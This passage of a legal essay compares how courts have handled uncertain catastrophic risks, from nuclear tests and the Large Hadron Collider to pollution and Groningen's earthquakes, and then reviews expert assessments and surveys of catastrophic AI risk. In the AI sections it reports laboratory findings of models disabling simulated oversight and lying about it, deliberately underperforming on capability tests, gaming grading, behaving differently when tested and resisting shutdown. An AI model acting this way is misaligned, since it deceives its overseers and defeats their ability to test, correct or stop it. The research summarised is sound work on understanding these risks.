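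*Athanassoglou* may carry less weight as a precedent today. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the same court held that Swiss judges had violated Article 6 by refusing to examine the women's association's claim properly. But that claim concerned climate change, for which the evidence of harm was much stronger than in *Athanassoglou*.

In *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, considered a complaint about underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific. After President Jacques Chirac announced the tests in June 1995, residents of Tahiti complained that radiation would cause cancer and contaminate fish, and that further explosions could crack the atolls and cause a catastrophic accident. They wanted France to wait until an independent international commission had found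 the tests safe. The Committee twice declined to request a halt, and France carried out six tests.

France argued that the level of radioactive caesium-137 in French Polynesia was only a third of that in France, and that several outside missions had inspected the test site. The claimants' lawyer conceded that it was too early to measure the contamination, because cancers can take ten to thirty years to appear.

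The Committee held that a claimant must show either actual harm or a "real threat" of it, and that the two claimants had shown neither. It said that the theory about a catastrophic accident was "highly controversial even in concerned scientific circles" and that the Committee could not determine whether it was correct. It rejected the complaint as inadmissible, though it repeated its view that nuclear weapons, including their testing, are among the greatest threats to the right to life.

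The European Commission of Human Rights, which then filtered cases for the Strasbourg court, rejected a similar complaint in December 1995. European Sources Online reports that the Commission considered "mere suspicion or conjecture" insufficient and said it was not its role to judge the scientific validity of the group's reports. In both proceedings, scientific disagreement favoured the state. This disadvantages claimants when the government controls the test site and therefore much of the evidence.

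### Black holes and the Large Hadron Collider

The German courts heard a more extreme claim. A German woman living in Zurich feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would produce tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth, perhaps within five years. Germany is a member of CERN, which runs the accelerator, and she wanted the German government to press CERN to limit the collisions to energies that older accelerators had already used safely.

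Most physicists saw no danger, for several independent reasons. The accelerator might not produce black holes at all. If it did, the black holes should evaporate at once, according to Stephen Hawking's theory. Even if that theory was wrong, cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the Earth's atmosphere without damage. And if such black holes could destroy large objects, some of the very dense stars that astronomers observe could not exist.

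The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, refused to hear the case, but its reasoning favours future claimants more than the result suggests. It held that the graver the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must protect people. For an event of "apocalyptic" scale, it must be practically certain, on the basis of science and technology, that the event will not happen. If experts are discussing a comprehensible way such a catastrophe could happen, or at least cannot completely rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions and end any participation of its own in the risky activity.

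People must accept what German lawyers call residual risk, the uncertainty that remains beyond reasonable doubt and at the limits of human knowledge. Nobody can eliminate it from a society that uses science and technology, and large experiments would hardly be possible if the state had to exclude every surprise. But the authorities must exhaust the available sources of knowledge and carry out an expert risk analysis before they accept such a risk.

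The judges then described what a warning needs before it triggers any duty to act or even to refute it:

- It must give a coherent account of how the activity could cause the harm, in a form that others can test independently.
- It must deal with counter-examples and attempts to refute it.
- In an advanced science such as physics, it must argue at an adequate technical level.
- It must not depend on supporting assumptions that contradict the established knowledge of the field.

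A few isolated warnings or a general distrust of the laws of physics are not enough to support a claim of grave risk. The complainant relied partly on ideas she called "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", which she herself said nobody had published or even outlined. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the judges' conclusion that she could not give "a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen. Even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models.

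The claimant could not make up for a missing explanation by pointing to the size of the disaster. The judges reasoned that if a large enough imagined harm could replace an explanation, anyone could block any research project by inventing a suitable catastrophe. This seems right, and it answers a common worry about claims based on very small probabilities of enormous harm. Under the German test, a claimant can rely on a very low probability but must first give some reason to think the danger exists.

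A minority scientific view could meet the test, even without an agreed probability, if its supporters had published a plausible mechanism that had survived serious criticism. However, the judges also said that the government may rely on established scientific knowledge, and that courts cannot settle a scientific controversy or replace a responsible official assessment with their own. So a claimant with a credible warning would do best to show that the government had not assessed it properly. The decision has limited authority because a panel of judges made these remarks in an order refusing to admit the complaint.

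### Precaution and the duty to investigate

In pollution cases, the European Court of Human Rights has treated uncertainty differently. The Council of Europe's *Tătar v. Romania* describes how a dam burst at a gold mine in Baia Mare, Romania, on 30 January 2000 and released cyanide into rivers as far as the Danube. Hungary estimated that the spill killed 1,000 tonnes of fish. Vasile Tătar and his son Paul lived about 100 metres from the plant. Paul had asthma, which he said the pollution had made worse.

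The European Court of Human Rights found insufficient proof that sodium cyanide from the plant had aggravated one claimant's asthma. Scientists did not know what dose could do so, and a doctor had diagnosed his asthma in 1996, before the plant opened. The judges said they might have reasoned from probabilities if the claimants had had convincing statistics, but a hospital document reporting some increase in respiratory disease was not enough.

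The judges still held unanimously that Romania had violated Article 8. Nobody had shown that the plant had made Paul ill, but the serious and substantial risk to the family's health and well-being obliged the state to take reasonable protective measures, both before the plant opened and after the accident.

A 1993 environmental study had already described the risks, including heavy-metal contamination if the dams failed. Nothing in the file showed that the authorities had discussed those risks before licensing the plant. They also withheld the study from attendees at two public meetings in 1999, where questions about the danger went unanswered. The judges could therefore fault the authorities' conduct without deciding how much cyanide was safe.

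Two of the judges wanted to go further and require the state to prove that the plant was harmless. They argued that the state's failure to provide information had made it nearly impossible for the claimants to prove that it was harmful. They also pointed out that doctors often cannot say why a particular person has lung cancer, although they know that smoking causes most cases. The majority did not shift the burden of proof, and it awarded the family no damages.

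In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, decided in January 2025, the European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to the right to life. For decades, criminal groups and businesses had illegally dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in parts of the provinces of Naples and Caserta known as the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires. Italy hardly disputed that the waste was dangerous, but it argued that none of the claimants had proved that the pollution had caused their own cancer or that of a dead relative.

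The European Court of Human Rights did not require this proof. It found a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, and considered the risk imminent because the claimants had lived for years among pollution they could not avoid. It referred to the precautionary approach in *Tătar* and held that uncertainty about the effects on a particular person "cannot negate the existence of a protective duty". Investigating the risk is one of the most important parts of that duty. If a lack of evidence excused the state, a government could avoid the duty by not looking for any.

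The Italian authorities were warned repeatedly. A parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates in 1996, and a year later an informer told parliament about the large-scale dumping. Studies in 2004 and 2005 raised credible concerns but did not establish a definite link between the waste and disease. In 2011, the US Navy took precautions for its own staff in the area. Yet the judges found no systematic attempt to map the pollution before 2013, and in 2021 the authorities had still not begun to test some of the land. The judges ruled that Italy had violated Article 2 and gave it two years to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up independent monitoring and create a public information platform.

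The judges could reach this result without a safe level of dioxin, but they needed a way to decide who was at risk, and they used Italy's own list of 90 affected municipalities. Several claimants lived just outside the listed area, some in places that it completely surrounded, and the judges rejected their complaints for lack of evidence. The list set an administrative boundary, not a scientific threshold, and the claimants said that officials had based it on presumptions. Still, it partly served as a benchmark for the people inside the area, because the state could hardly deny a risk that it had officially recognised.

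Commentary by Strasbourg Observers calls this approach to causation and scientific evidence noteworthy, and finds the same precaution implicit in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. The European Court of Human Rights continued in this direction in May 2025 in *L.F. and Others v. Italy*, a case about a foundry near Salerno. It found that exposure to the pollution had made people living within six kilometres more vulnerable to illness.

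The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea stated the principle more generally in its climate opinion of May 2024. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Harm and the Marine Environment*, the tribunal held that "scientific certainty is not required" when states determine which measures are necessary, and that states must apply the precautionary approach. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not mention that approach, but the tribunal derived it from the treaty's definition of pollution, which includes substances that are likely to cause harm as well as those that already have. The tribunal also said that measures should follow the best available science.

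### How far does the precautionary principle bind?

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN environment conference in 1992. It covers only measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The declaration is not a treaty, but states have since written versions of the principle into many environmental treaties. Lawyers disagree about whether the principle also binds states that have not agreed to it, and whether it applies to dangers other than environmental damage.

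International courts have mostly avoided deciding whether the precautionary principle is binding law. In 1998, the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled on Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. It declined to say whether the principle had become part of general international law, but held that the principle could not override trade law's requirement for a risk assessment. In 2011, a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal saw only "a trend" towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Some governments and tribunals prefer the word "approach" to "principle" because it sounds less like a binding rule.

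The EU treaties mention the principle only in connection with the environment, but EU judges have also applied it to medicines and food. In 2002 they upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that this use made human infections harder to treat. They added that a purely hypothetical risk would not justify such a measure, a limit similar to the one the German judges set in the collider case. However, the EU cases mostly concern whether authorities may act under uncertainty, and a claimant who wants to force a government to act needs a rule that requires action.

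The European Court of Human Rights has not fully settled the status of the precautionary principle either. In *Tătar*, it wrote that the principle "recommends" that states not delay effective and proportionate measures, a word that does not usually describe a binding duty. It then quoted a broader version from EU law that covers health and consumer safety as well as the environment. But *Tătar* and *Cannavacciuolo* both concerned pollution, and the binding duties came from Article 8 in the first case and Article 2 in the second. The court used the principle to reject an excuse for inaction, much as the Dutch courts did in *Urgenda*.

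The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because acting and not acting often both carry risks. If a regulator delays a new medicine because it may have side effects, patients may die from the disease it would have treated. The usual reply is that a moderate version requires the authorities to investigate and take measures in proportion to the danger, but does not require a ban. The judges in the two pollution cases required roughly the same.

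Courts can reach results similar to those of the precautionary principle without relying on it. Writers who argue that precaution obliges states to regulate AI may therefore have less need than they think to extend the principle beyond the environment. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the judges supported the duty to investigate by citing *Kurt v. Austria*, a case about how police should assess the risk that a violent husband poses to his family. The German sliding scale comes from the constitutional right to life. A duty to assess a known threat to life therefore seems to extend well beyond environmental law, whether or not the precautionary principle does.

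### Standards from statutes, regulators and experts

In the remaining cases, the judges had a standard that someone else had written. One such case was the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Kalkar* decision of 8 August 1978, about a fast breeder reactor near the Dutch border. Fast breeders produce more nuclear fuel than they use. A local farmer had challenged the reactor's construction permit, and the administrative court hearing his case asked whether the nuclear licensing law was constitutional in allowing such reactors. The law required operators to take the precautions against damage that were necessary according to the state of science and technology, but it set no figure for acceptable risk.

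The judges upheld the law. They held that requiring parliament to rule out every danger with absolute certainty would ignore the limits of human knowledge and make it almost impossible to license any technology. Practical reason had to be enough, they said, and everyone had to bear the remaining uncertainty. The idea of residual risk in the collider case comes from this ruling.

The standard was still demanding, because the authorities could license a reactor only if damage was practically impossible according to the latest science. They had to refuse the licence if engineers could not yet build a necessary safeguard. The judges saw the lack of a numerical limit as an advantage, because a fixed number would have become outdated, while the general wording required more protection as knowledge improved. The farmer lost the constitutional argument, but the reactor never operated.

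In the later collider case, the Bundesverfassungsgericht explained why *Kalkar* did not help the complainant. Everyone in *Kalkar* agreed that the reactor would contain deadly radioactive material, and the dispute was about whether engineers could control it. In the collider case, the dispute was about whether there was a danger at all. The same distinction would separate a claim about a substance known to be toxic from one about an effect that nobody has observed.

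Japanese judges had a more detailed standard for the Ikata 3 reactor, which is about 130 kilometres from the volcano Mount Aso. Residents sued the operator, Shikoku Electric Power, rather than the state. The nuclear regulator's guide on volcanoes required operators to consider every relevant volcano within 160 kilometres. If they could not show that the chance of an eruption during the reactor's lifetime was small enough, and could not estimate the size of a future eruption, they had to assume it would match the largest in the volcano's past. The guide did not allow a reactor on a site that flows of hot gas and ash from such an eruption might reach.

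On 13 December 2017, the Hiroshima High Court applied these steps from the regulator's guide literally. Volcanologists could not predict when Aso would erupt or how strongly, so the judges had to assume an eruption like the one about 90,000 years ago. The operator had not shown that flows from such an eruption would fail to reach the site, and the court ordered it to keep the reactor shut until the end of September 2018. The judges recognised that society might accept such a remote risk, but held that a court could not rewrite the guide for that reason.

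In March 2018, the regulator published a note explaining that society accepts the risk of a giant eruption unless there is specific evidence that one is likely. On 25 September, different judges at the same court lifted the injunction on much the same ground, noting that such eruptions are extremely rare and that the country generally takes no precautions against them. The court stopped the reactor again in January 2020, partly because it thought the company had underestimated how much ash a smaller eruption could produce. It lifted that order in March 2021.

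Knowledge of the volcano hardly changed between the 2017 and 2018 rulings. The judges disagreed over whether to apply the guide as written or interpret it according to the risks society tolerates. A written standard can therefore let a claimant win without an agreed probability of disaster, but the protection is weak if the body that wrote the standard can weaken it by reinterpreting it a few months later. The later reading may well be more sensible, since an eruption of that size would devastate much of the surrounding region even without a reactor. But the judges did not base that reading on volcanology, because volcanologists cannot determine what risk a society accepts.

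The clearest example of a numerical standard comes from the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands. Gas extraction had caused earthquakes there for years, including one of magnitude 3.6 in 2012, and had damaged many thousands of buildings. On the advice of an expert committee, the government had adopted a safety norm that nobody should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a building collapse caused by an earthquake. For a person living at that limit, the risk over fifty years is about 1 in 2,000.

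This norm of 1 in 100,000 is a risk threshold, a level of probability and severity above which people treat an activity as unacceptable. Seismologists and engineers can estimate the danger in a particular house, though with wide margins of error. The threshold is a judgment about how much danger residents should have to accept. The 1.5°C limit is a similar judgment, which governments also made with scientific advice.

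On 15 November 2017, the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for most disputes with the government, annulled the minister's decision on how much gas the operator could extract. The minister had based the amount mainly on the country's need for gas. Some houses did not yet meet the norm, and it was unclear when builders would finish strengthening them. The judges held that the minister had not properly explained why the remaining risk to residents was acceptable, or what the government could do to reduce demand for gas.

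The judges gave the minister a year to make a new decision rather than calculating a safe level of gas extraction themselves. They let extraction continue in the meantime at up to 21.6 billion cubic metres a year. The norm helped them identify what the minister had to explain, and their remedy resembled the duty to justify in the later Bonaire case. After another strong earthquake in January 2018, the government decided to end extraction, and production stopped in October 2023.

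### Does harm already under way explain who wins?

In all three lasting victories, something had visibly gone wrong before the court ruled. The table compares whether anything had visibly gone wrong in each case and what the authorities had done about the risk.

| Case | Harm already under way? | What had the authorities done? | Result for the claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kalkar* (1978) | No | Required strict precautions by law | Lost |
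| *Bordes* (1996) | Not shown | Monitored the sites and admitted outside missions | Lost |
| *Athanassoglou* (2000) | No | Reviewed the reactor's safety in detail | Lost |
| Large Hadron Collider (2010) | No | Assessed the risk and found none | Lost |
| *Tătar* (2009) | Yes | Licensed the plant without discussing known risks | Won |
| *Cannavacciuolo* (2025) | Yes | Made no systematic assessment until 2013 | Won |
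| Groningen (2017) | Yes | Assessed the risk but did not justify accepting it | Won |
| Ikata (2017–2018) | No | Approved a site that did not meet the guide, according to the first ruling | Won, then lost |

Existing harm clearly helps a claim. It shows that the danger is more than theoretical, makes it easier to call the risk imminent, and gives the judge a record of what officials knew and when. The one claim that succeeded without existing harm, against the Ikata reactor, succeeded for only nine months.

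But harm already under way only partly explains these rulings. Paul Tătar could not show that the plant had made his asthma worse, and the judges held that Romania already had a duty to assess the risk before the plant opened. In *Cannavacciuolo*, both healthy residents and people with cancer could rely on the right to life. In each lasting victory, the judges criticised the authorities for failing to investigate a danger, to act on what they knew or to explain why they accepted it. In *Athanassoglou* and the collider case, the judges pointed to official safety assessments when they rejected the claims.

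These two explanations are hard to separate, because visible harm and poor official conduct occurred together in all three lasting victories. Eight prominent cases from different legal systems, three of which arose from a single reactor, are not enough to show which matters more. A better test would be a claim about a credible danger that had not yet hurt anyone and that the government had never assessed. *Tătar* and the German duty to exhaust the available sources of knowledge would support the claimant. *Athanassoglou* would be the government's best precedent, at least if the claimant could not show that the danger was imminent.

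## What do scientists agree on about catastrophic AI risk?

Nobody has a record of harm from catastrophic AI risk, such as the rising cancer rates that people could point to when they sued Italy over toxic waste. A claimant would therefore have to rely on what experts expect, and a judge would probably look for an equivalent of the IPCC's reports. Two international assessments by groups of scientists come closest. Both groups take the danger seriously and found that developers cannot yet guarantee how their systems will behave. But neither group estimated how likely a catastrophe is, and researchers who have given numbers in surveys disagree enormously.

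### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of an assessment that governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Governments wanted a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. The report reviews research published before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations.

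More than 30 people wrote the report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the EU, nominated experts to review the drafts. The published list of nominating countries does not include the United States. Civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also commented. The writers had full discretion over the text, and the report carries a disclaimer that it may not represent the views of any particular contributor or government. The agreement behind the report is therefore fairly loose, since critics could object to the drafts but nobody had to endorse every sentence.

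The report's strongest evidence on misuse concerns the knowledge AI models can provide. In one study, an AI model outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But making a weapon also requires equipment, controlled materials and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much protection these barriers still provide. The experiments that might settle this are hard to run because they could break national security laws or the treaty against biological weapons.

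Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that people cannot regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for it:

- The systems have the necessary capabilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans.
- They tend to use those capabilities against people's intentions.
- People deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm.

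The report gives a simple example of how the second condition can arise. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, always leaving the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

Researchers have seen early signs of the first condition in laboratories. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Others did worse on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. But the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and the report concluded that the systems of late 2025 could not cause a loss of control.

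This account would partly meet the test that German judges set in the Large Hadron Collider case, which required a coherent explanation of how the harm could occur that others could check. Researchers can test the three conditions separately, and the warning does not contradict established knowledge in the field. The weak point is the step from laboratory behaviour to catastrophe, because Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to determine whether and how today's behaviour would scale up. Some experts they cite think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that people will notice and stop dangerous behaviour in time.

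The writers also declined to predict how fast AI will improve. They presented four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work, and considered all four plausible.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations (2026). Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. On 1 July 2026 the panel released its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

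The members took office in February and wrote the report in about a month and a half. At the launch, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Ressa called its contents "the minimum we all agree on" and said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. The written disclaimer, which a government's lawyers would certainly quote, describes only a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point.

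The panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It expects that novices may be able to misuse advanced AI to do harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. It is somewhat firmer about loss of control than the earlier report was. It finds that this risk grows significantly as people give AI systems more freedom to act, that current oversight cannot adequately manage it, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

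Policymakers therefore face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. They need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Courts face a similar problem when they require proof of imminent danger, as the dissenting judges pointed out in the Beznau reactor case.

The panel also lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, two of which matter here. AI is making it easier for non-experts to develop biological agents, but the panel considers the extent of the risk poorly understood. It also found little evidence on whether existing AI rules work in practice. A court would therefore struggle to judge whether a state is delivering enough protection, even if it knew how much was necessary.

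The panel does not cover military AI, because the United Nations resolution limits it to non-military matters. The panel interprets this limit as also excluding the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to sue a state over its own weapons programme.

A judge should not count the two assessments as fully independent confirmation of each other. Bengio led both, two advisers on the first report sit on the UN panel, and the panel cites the first report for the evidence dilemma. The second assessment adds weight mainly because the panel has a mandate from the General Assembly and members from many parts of the world, not only the few countries that build advanced AI.

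### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

A claimant who wanted numbers would have to use surveys and forecasting tournaments. For the best-known survey, in 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 of them took part, or 15 per cent. One question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, among 1,321 researchers, the median answer to this question was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

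The organisers assigned different wordings at random to see whether the answers would change. When the question specified the next hundred years, the median was also 5 per cent. When it named a particular cause, people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because extinction from one kind of AI failure cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Each version went to different people, so no respondent was inconsistent, but a few extra words apparently doubled the result. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction also varied with the question, from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

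Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had at most discussed the social effects of very advanced AI a few times gave the same median as the whole group, 5 per cent. This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it also shows that people who had thought little about the subject arrived at the same median. The organisers see little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but they defend the survey because it disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

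Researchers have used forecasting tournaments to compare AI specialists with superforecasters, people who have made unusually accurate predictions about world events. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. When answers of zero are excluded, the middle 90 per cent of estimates from both groups combined ranged from less than one in a million to 37 per cent.

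Bengio and colleagues describe a more recent pilot study with a similar gap on a related question. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among AI specialists and 8 per cent among superforecasters.

Neither group has a strong record of forecasting AI progress. Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts with results on AI tests. Specialists and superforecasters both expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). This is reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but it does not show that either group underestimates the danger, because someone can correctly predict that an AI model will pass a mathematics test and still be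 wrong about whether it will harm anyone.

In the largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Of the 24 kinds of risk they rated, the experts gave 18 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. The figure was highest, at 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design.

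These figures are based on a much broader definition of catastrophe than the earlier ones, which helps explain why they look much more alarming. The threshold was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to these definitions could move some risks above or below 10 per cent, and they describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies.

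| Who answered | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Experts questioned by Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities within five years | 21.5% (mean) |
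| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 50.5% (mean) |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard audience that chose to attend a discussion of the subject, which shows how much the result depends on who answers.

Even careful researchers can misdescribe such results, and in a lawsuit opposing counsel would probably find the mistake. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, set up a standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The institute first presented one result as a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. The institute corrected the wording after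 readers complained, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

### Why an opinion differs from a model's result

Suppose a court hears eleven experts. Five put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, one at 5 per cent and five at 40 per cent. The median is 5 per cent, although only one expert believes it, and the mean is almost 19 per cent. Neither figure is a risk the experts agree on. The gap between the median and mean in the 2023 survey suggests that a minority of researchers also gave very high answers.

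Scientists calculate the probabilities in a carbon budget from measured inputs, each with a stated uncertainty. Other scientists can repeat the calculation, challenge an input and see how much the answer changes. IPCC scientists also use judgment, especially when they decide how far to trust their models, so the difference from AI risk estimates is partly one of degree. But a lawyer can cross-examine a climate scientist about specific numbers in the calculation, and can mostly ask an AI researcher only why they believe a 5 per cent estimate.

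Climate models also let scientists estimate how much warming a cut in emissions would prevent, but nobody can calculate the effect of a national AI law this way. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to imagine that governments and companies took pragmatic precautions, the number of risks with more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe fell to five. That suggests the experts think precautions would help, but this is also an opinion and does not show which precaution would help or by how much.

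Respondents can agree on an estimate of risk without having measured it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI language models the question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The human researchers' answers had ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The models probably agree so closely because developers train them on much the same text. A court would have to ask whether human experts who have read the same arguments and work in the same few institutions agree for a similar reason.

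### Self-accelerating AI, or slow institutions?

Experts who follow the field closely still disagree about basic questions. The United Nations panel notes that developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code, and that some forecasters expect this to speed up AI development. It adds that faster progress makes a loss of control more likely, because systems that might outsmart people would be harder to control. Another worry is that models learn to game the grading because developers reward them for high scores rather than for helping people. Bengio and colleagues document this behaviour in tests, though it remains disputed whether it could lead to a loss of control.

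In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. They compare AI with earlier technologies such as electricity, and argue that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes the world. They also stress the gap between how well AI does on standard tests and how useful it is in practice, and doubt that AI will make a sudden leap to superintelligence.

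Kapoor and Narayanan both contributed to the International AI Safety Report, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser, so its cautious wording had to accommodate views like theirs. Better test scores are unlikely to settle the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such scores predict AI's practical effects. The main disagreement is over whether institutions will slow AI's effects enough for people to notice failures and correct them. For example, a company might let an AI agent run its whole computer network as soon as the agent is good enough, or it might take years to change its procedures.

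Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society better able to withstand AI failures and misuse and to recover from them. A government therefore could not use their argument in court to show that no protection was necessary, although it could use it to argue for strengthening hospitals and computer networks before restricting AI developers.

Recent evidence supports the view that the hazard is real. Bengio and colleagues write that an AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of a computer intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. The United Nations panel reports that in 2026 advanced models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The panel also finds growing evidence that AI agents violate their instructions.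 In laboratories, some AI systems have done so to avoid being shut down.

The intrusion shows that people already misuse AI outside the laboratory, whereas the evidence of AI systems resisting shutdown comes from experiments. None of this shows how likely a catastrophe is. Estimating that would require knowing how often people or AI systems get the opportunity to do serious harm, how often they take it, and how often a break-in could grow into something that kills many people. Nobody has good figures for the last of these.

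### How do the AI assessments compare with the IPCC's?

Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line. They nominated reviewers for the International AI Safety Report and created the UN panel, but they did not approve the text of either AI assessment. A government that disputes one of the AI findings in court would therefore not be contradicting text its own delegates had approved. This would weaken the AI reports before a Belgian court that looks for "scientific and political consensus". It might matter less to American judges, who tend to value the IPCC for its neutrality and peer review. However, six weeks of drafting is hardly comparable to a full IPCC round.

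The IPCC also has a fixed scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. The UN panel wrote that the lack of adequate risk management "may" lead to catastrophe, which could mean one chance in two or one in a million. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". That description is probably accurate, but it would be hard for a judge to use if the law requires more protection as the probability rises.

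Climate scientists can add up emissions from every country because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. AI researchers have no equivalent unit. The risks from individual AI models can't simply be added together, and the same model can be safe in one company and dangerous in another that gives it access to a power grid. Researchers can measure the computing power that developers use to train a model, and some governments use it to decide which rules apply, but it is not a measure of harm. Without a shared unit, litigants cannot argue about each state's fair share, as they do at length in climate cases.

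The two fields also differ in how far scientists can test their predictions. Climate scientists can run a model for the twentieth century and compare the results with temperature records. AI developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and tests before release often poorly predict how it will behave afterwards. Some models can now recognise tests and behave differently during them.

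The closest thing to a tested regularity in AI is the growth in the length of software tasks that systems can complete. Researchers measure how long a task takes a skilled person and then check whether an AI system can complete it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of task that leading systems can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months. The trend is evidence of how quickly a government may have to act, but it does not show at what length of task, if any, a system becomes able to escape human control.

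Finally, climate scientists can check their estimates against a long record of outcomes, such as deaths in past heatwaves and the warming that followed earlier forecasts. Engineers who applied the Dutch safety norm for the Groningen gas field also had a record, in the buildings that earthquakes had already damaged. There has been no AI catastrophe, so nobody can check whether the researchers who said 5 per cent were better judges than those who said 0.1 or 50.

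### Does AI need its own IPCC?

Some of these differences could shrink if governments gave the UN panel more time, money and authority. One objection is that a body like the IPCC would always be too slow to keep up with AI. An IPCC round takes several years, and the UN panel noted that the top AI score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.

Access to evidence is probably a harder problem, and a faster panel would still face it. The IPCC assesses published research, most of which comes from universities and public institutes, but much of the important evidence about advanced AI belongs to the companies that build it. According to the panel, these companies largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share.

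Consensus may also be a poor way to describe rare disasters. At the launch, Ressa said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they "build toward the center", and she called the result the floor of their concern, not the ceiling. Findings reached this way are harder to attack in court, but they tend to leave out the unlikely outcomes on which the possibility of catastrophe depends.

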